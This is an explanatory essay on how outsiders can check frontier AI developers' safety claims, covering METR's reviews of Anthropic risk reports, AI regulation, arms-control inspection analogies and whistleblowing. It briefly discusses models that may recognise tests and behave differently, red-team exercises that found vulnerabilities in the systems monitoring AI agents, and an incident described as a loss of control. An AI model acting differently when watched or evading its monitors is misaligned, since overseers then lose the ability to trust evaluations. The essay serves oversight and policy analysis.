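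Combining several pieces of evidence is legitimate if they are independent. Suppose a reviewer starts with odds of 1 to 9 that a model is severely misaligned, a probability of 10%. The reviewer then gets three pieces of evidence, each four times as likely if the model is sound as if it is misaligned. If they are independent, the odds fall to 1 to 576, or about 0.2%. But if all three depend on the model not noticing that it is being tested, they amount to one piece of evidence, and the odds fall only to 1 to 36, or 2.7%. The estimated risk is then about 16 times as high, from the same test results. Anthropic's list of limitations includes the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes.

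A reviewer at a desk can find this sort of weakness, along with missing steps, evidence about the wrong model, and conclusions that go beyond the data. Claim 7, that the company has considered enough kinds of threat, is much harder to check because the evidence against it would be a danger nobody thought of.

A reviewer also cannot tell from the document whether a safeguard was running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that Anthropic disclosed in the same report: filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on conversations with contractors for eleven months, up to April 2026. An argument that relied on those filters could have been logical and still wrong about these conversations.

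### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026, and its access varied a good deal. For its March 2026 review of a report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received five passages withheld from the public and a draft of Anthropic's internal review. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* had raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that part for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They saw only the internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but it cut nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions after the company's comments.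 Mowshowitz's summary is that METR questioned the method but agreed that the risk was low.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) went much further, because it drew on an 11-week investigation inside the company. It also used a private version of the report and extensive data that Anthropic has not published. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models that existed on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Both judgements can be right, because the threshold is meant to give notice before the risk becomes high.

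The investigators compared benchmark scores, interviewed employees and looked at informal staff polls. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they found that the pace had roughly doubled, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8 times. Staff who used the strongest internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, which was probably too optimistic. In the formula Tadepalli used for research labour and compute, 12 times the labour alone would speed up progress about fourfold, though not everyone was using that model.

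A range that wide makes a threshold hard to apply. If the company's threshold were a doubling of the pace, two honest reviewers could disagree about whether Anthropic had crossed it. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and had read her colleagues' findings, went further than the formal review and wrote that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed already. Mowshowitz quotes her in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

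Anyone can redo the multiplication in an emissions inventory, but readers of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) have to decide whether to trust METR. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose the redactions and list important evidence it could not discuss. It added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

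### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, relies mostly on reports from the developers themselves. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if an incident puts lives in imminent danger. They must also send the state regular summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from models they use internally. When they release a model, they must disclose how much outside evaluators took part in assessing it, but the law does not require them to use any. A violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million.

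The European Union comes closer to requiring inspection. Its duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. A code of practice from July 2025 offers developers one way to comply. Signatories whose models pose a systemic risk must send the Commission a report on each model, similar to a safety case, explaining why they consider the risk acceptable. They must also have independent outsiders evaluate the model, unless it resembles one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused. Fines for breaching the duties can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, or $900 million on a turnover of $30 billion.

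Neither set of rules puts an evaluator inside the company for months. In his November essay, Amodei proposed that American legislation require this, alongside risk assessments, audits and limits on the speed of development. Courts can already compel a company to disclose some of what evaluators cannot see, such as internal messages, but lawsuits usually come after something has gone wrong. California sued OpenAI the week the company announced its assessors, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

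### Inspectors from a rival state

If an American company invited an American nonprofit to inspect it, the nonprofit's verdict would probably not reassure the Chinese government. Rival states would want to send their own inspectors, and they have often failed to agree on how many inspections to allow. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Inspectors had to visit because earthquake sensors could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but visits were also an opportunity to spy. Partly because of this dispute, the treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

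An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, uses this episode to explain why arms control is so rare, drawing on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. A state needs enough access to be sure its rival is complying, but the same access can expose weaknesses in the rival that the state could exploit in a later crisis. Sometimes no level of access satisfies both states.

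If each visit has a 30% chance of exposing a secret programme, three visits would catch it 66% of the time and seven would catch it 92%. Each visit also reveals information that harms the host by 1 unit, and the whole agreement is worth 5 units to the host, so it will accept at most five visits. If its rival insists on a 90% chance of detection, which takes seven visits, there is no deal, although both sides want one. Better instruments that raised the chance to 45% a visit would make four visits enough. Alternatively, the host could accept all seven if it could hide more, so that each visit did only 0.7 units of harm.

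The trade-off is mild for missiles in silos, which are large, fixed and distinctive enough for satellites to count without inspectors entering a base. It is severe for biotechnology, because a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the factory around it may be full of commercial secrets unrelated to weapons.

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans biological weapons but has no standing body to verify that its members comply. Members exchange yearly declarations about high-security laboratories and other matters, but nobody checks what they declare. The Soviet Union joined at the start and then ran a huge weapons programme behind a civilian organisation. Negotiators spent years on a verification protocol, but the talks collapsed in 2001. The War on the Rocks article attributes the collapse to disputes over commercial confidentiality, biodefence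 and export controls as well as to the technology, so the difficulty of telling a weapons plant from a brewery only partly explains the failure.

Data centres are somewhere in between, because outsiders can see the buildings but not what the chips are doing. Safety work is more like the fermenter, because the evidence is in code, training data and staff conversations, alongside the methods a developer most wants to protect. AI also makes the trade-off worse over time, because analysts with better software could work out from harmless-looking reports how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a rival can store today's data until such software exists.

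### Showing less

Arms inspectors have long used methods that let them check one thing without seeing anything else. Under the START treaties, an American or Russian crew could cover the warheads on a missile before the other side's inspectors arrived, so that the inspectors could count the warheads without studying their design. The War on the Rocks article proposes something similar for large training runs. A jointly run office would receive only narrowly defined records, of the kind that compute verification schemes could supply, and would ask for a controlled visit if the records were inconsistent. The inspected country could check what the office had collected, kept and passed on. Whether this would work against a hostile government is conjecture, by the article's own account.

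A channel that carries little information is enough for a narrow question, such as how many warheads are on a missile or whether a training run was declared. A judgement about safety work depends on context and reasons, and METR's experience suggests that the reasons are often confidential. A channel that carried only the verdict "low risk" would be secure, but a rival government would have little reason to believe the verdict.

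Evaluators who hold such secrets also become targets. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys to public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but a group that held confidential information from several developers would attract more capable attackers.

Reciprocal access gives each side leverage, because if one country refuses a visit, the other can refuse too. That helps when both have about as much to hide. In AI the leader usually reveals more than it learns, so the country behind has more reason to accept reciprocal inspections. Such inspections are also more fragile than satellite monitoring. American and Russian inspections of each other's nuclear forces stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and the treaty that provided for them expired in February 2026.

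Insiders could do some of the inspectors' work, since they already have the context. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest giving whistleblowers legal protection, secure channels and rewards. Their model is the American securities regulator, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties that result from a tip. Three people who exposed the misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch shared $83 million, a fifth of the $415 million settlement.

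Wasil and colleagues note that a determined violator could stop employees from reaching anyone. Like Baker and colleagues, they therefore suggest regular in-person contact. A reward might persuade an engineer to report violations in a country with independent courts, but an engineer who took one from a rival power for reporting a government's secret project would risk a treason charge.

Even within one country, staff may conclude that talking to outsiders is dangerous. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026, reportedly over how they shared information in an outside collaboration. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators. Whether or not the company had good grounds, employees will know about the dismissals when they decide what to tell the new assessors.

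### Can two judgements be compared?

Parties to an agreement need to know whether one developer does less than another, and inspectors mostly report in words. Anthropic calls one risk "low" and another "very unlikely". If an evaluator at OpenAI used the same words, the probabilities they meant might still differ tenfold. Climate scientists had the same problem and attached numbers to the words. In IPCC reports, "very unlikely" means a probability of at most 10% and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1%. AI inspectors could adopt a similar scale, but it would have to go much lower, because a 10% chance of catastrophe would be unacceptable.

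Inspectors may also agree less than it seems. Suppose two of them examine the same ten practices at one company, each approves eight, and their verdicts match on eight. If each had picked eight practices to approve at random, their verdicts would still have matched on 6.8 on average. Nobody can make this comparison for real AI evaluators until two teams have separately assessed the same company. The nearest example so far is a disagreement about Anthropic's recent speed-up. METR, working inside the company, concluded that AI accounted for most of it, while Tadepalli put AI's share below half.

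Sending the same people to several companies offers the best chance of comparing them, and METR has come close to doing this. In March 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. In October one person from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. But the OpenAI exercise had twice the working time, and the Anthropic exercise covered only some of the company's systems, so a longer list of faults at OpenAI would not prove that its monitoring was worse.

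The developers' precautions against leaks make such comparisons harder. Reuters reported that the measures under discussion included a ban on evaluators working inside two companies at once. At Anthropic, even METR researchers on other Anthropic projects cannot see the embedded team's work. Such rules protect trade secrets, but they also keep any one person from examining two companies closely. American bank examiners work under similar secrecy and still grade every bank from 1 to 5 on the same six subjects, because they follow one manual, work for public agencies and have access to every bank they supervise.
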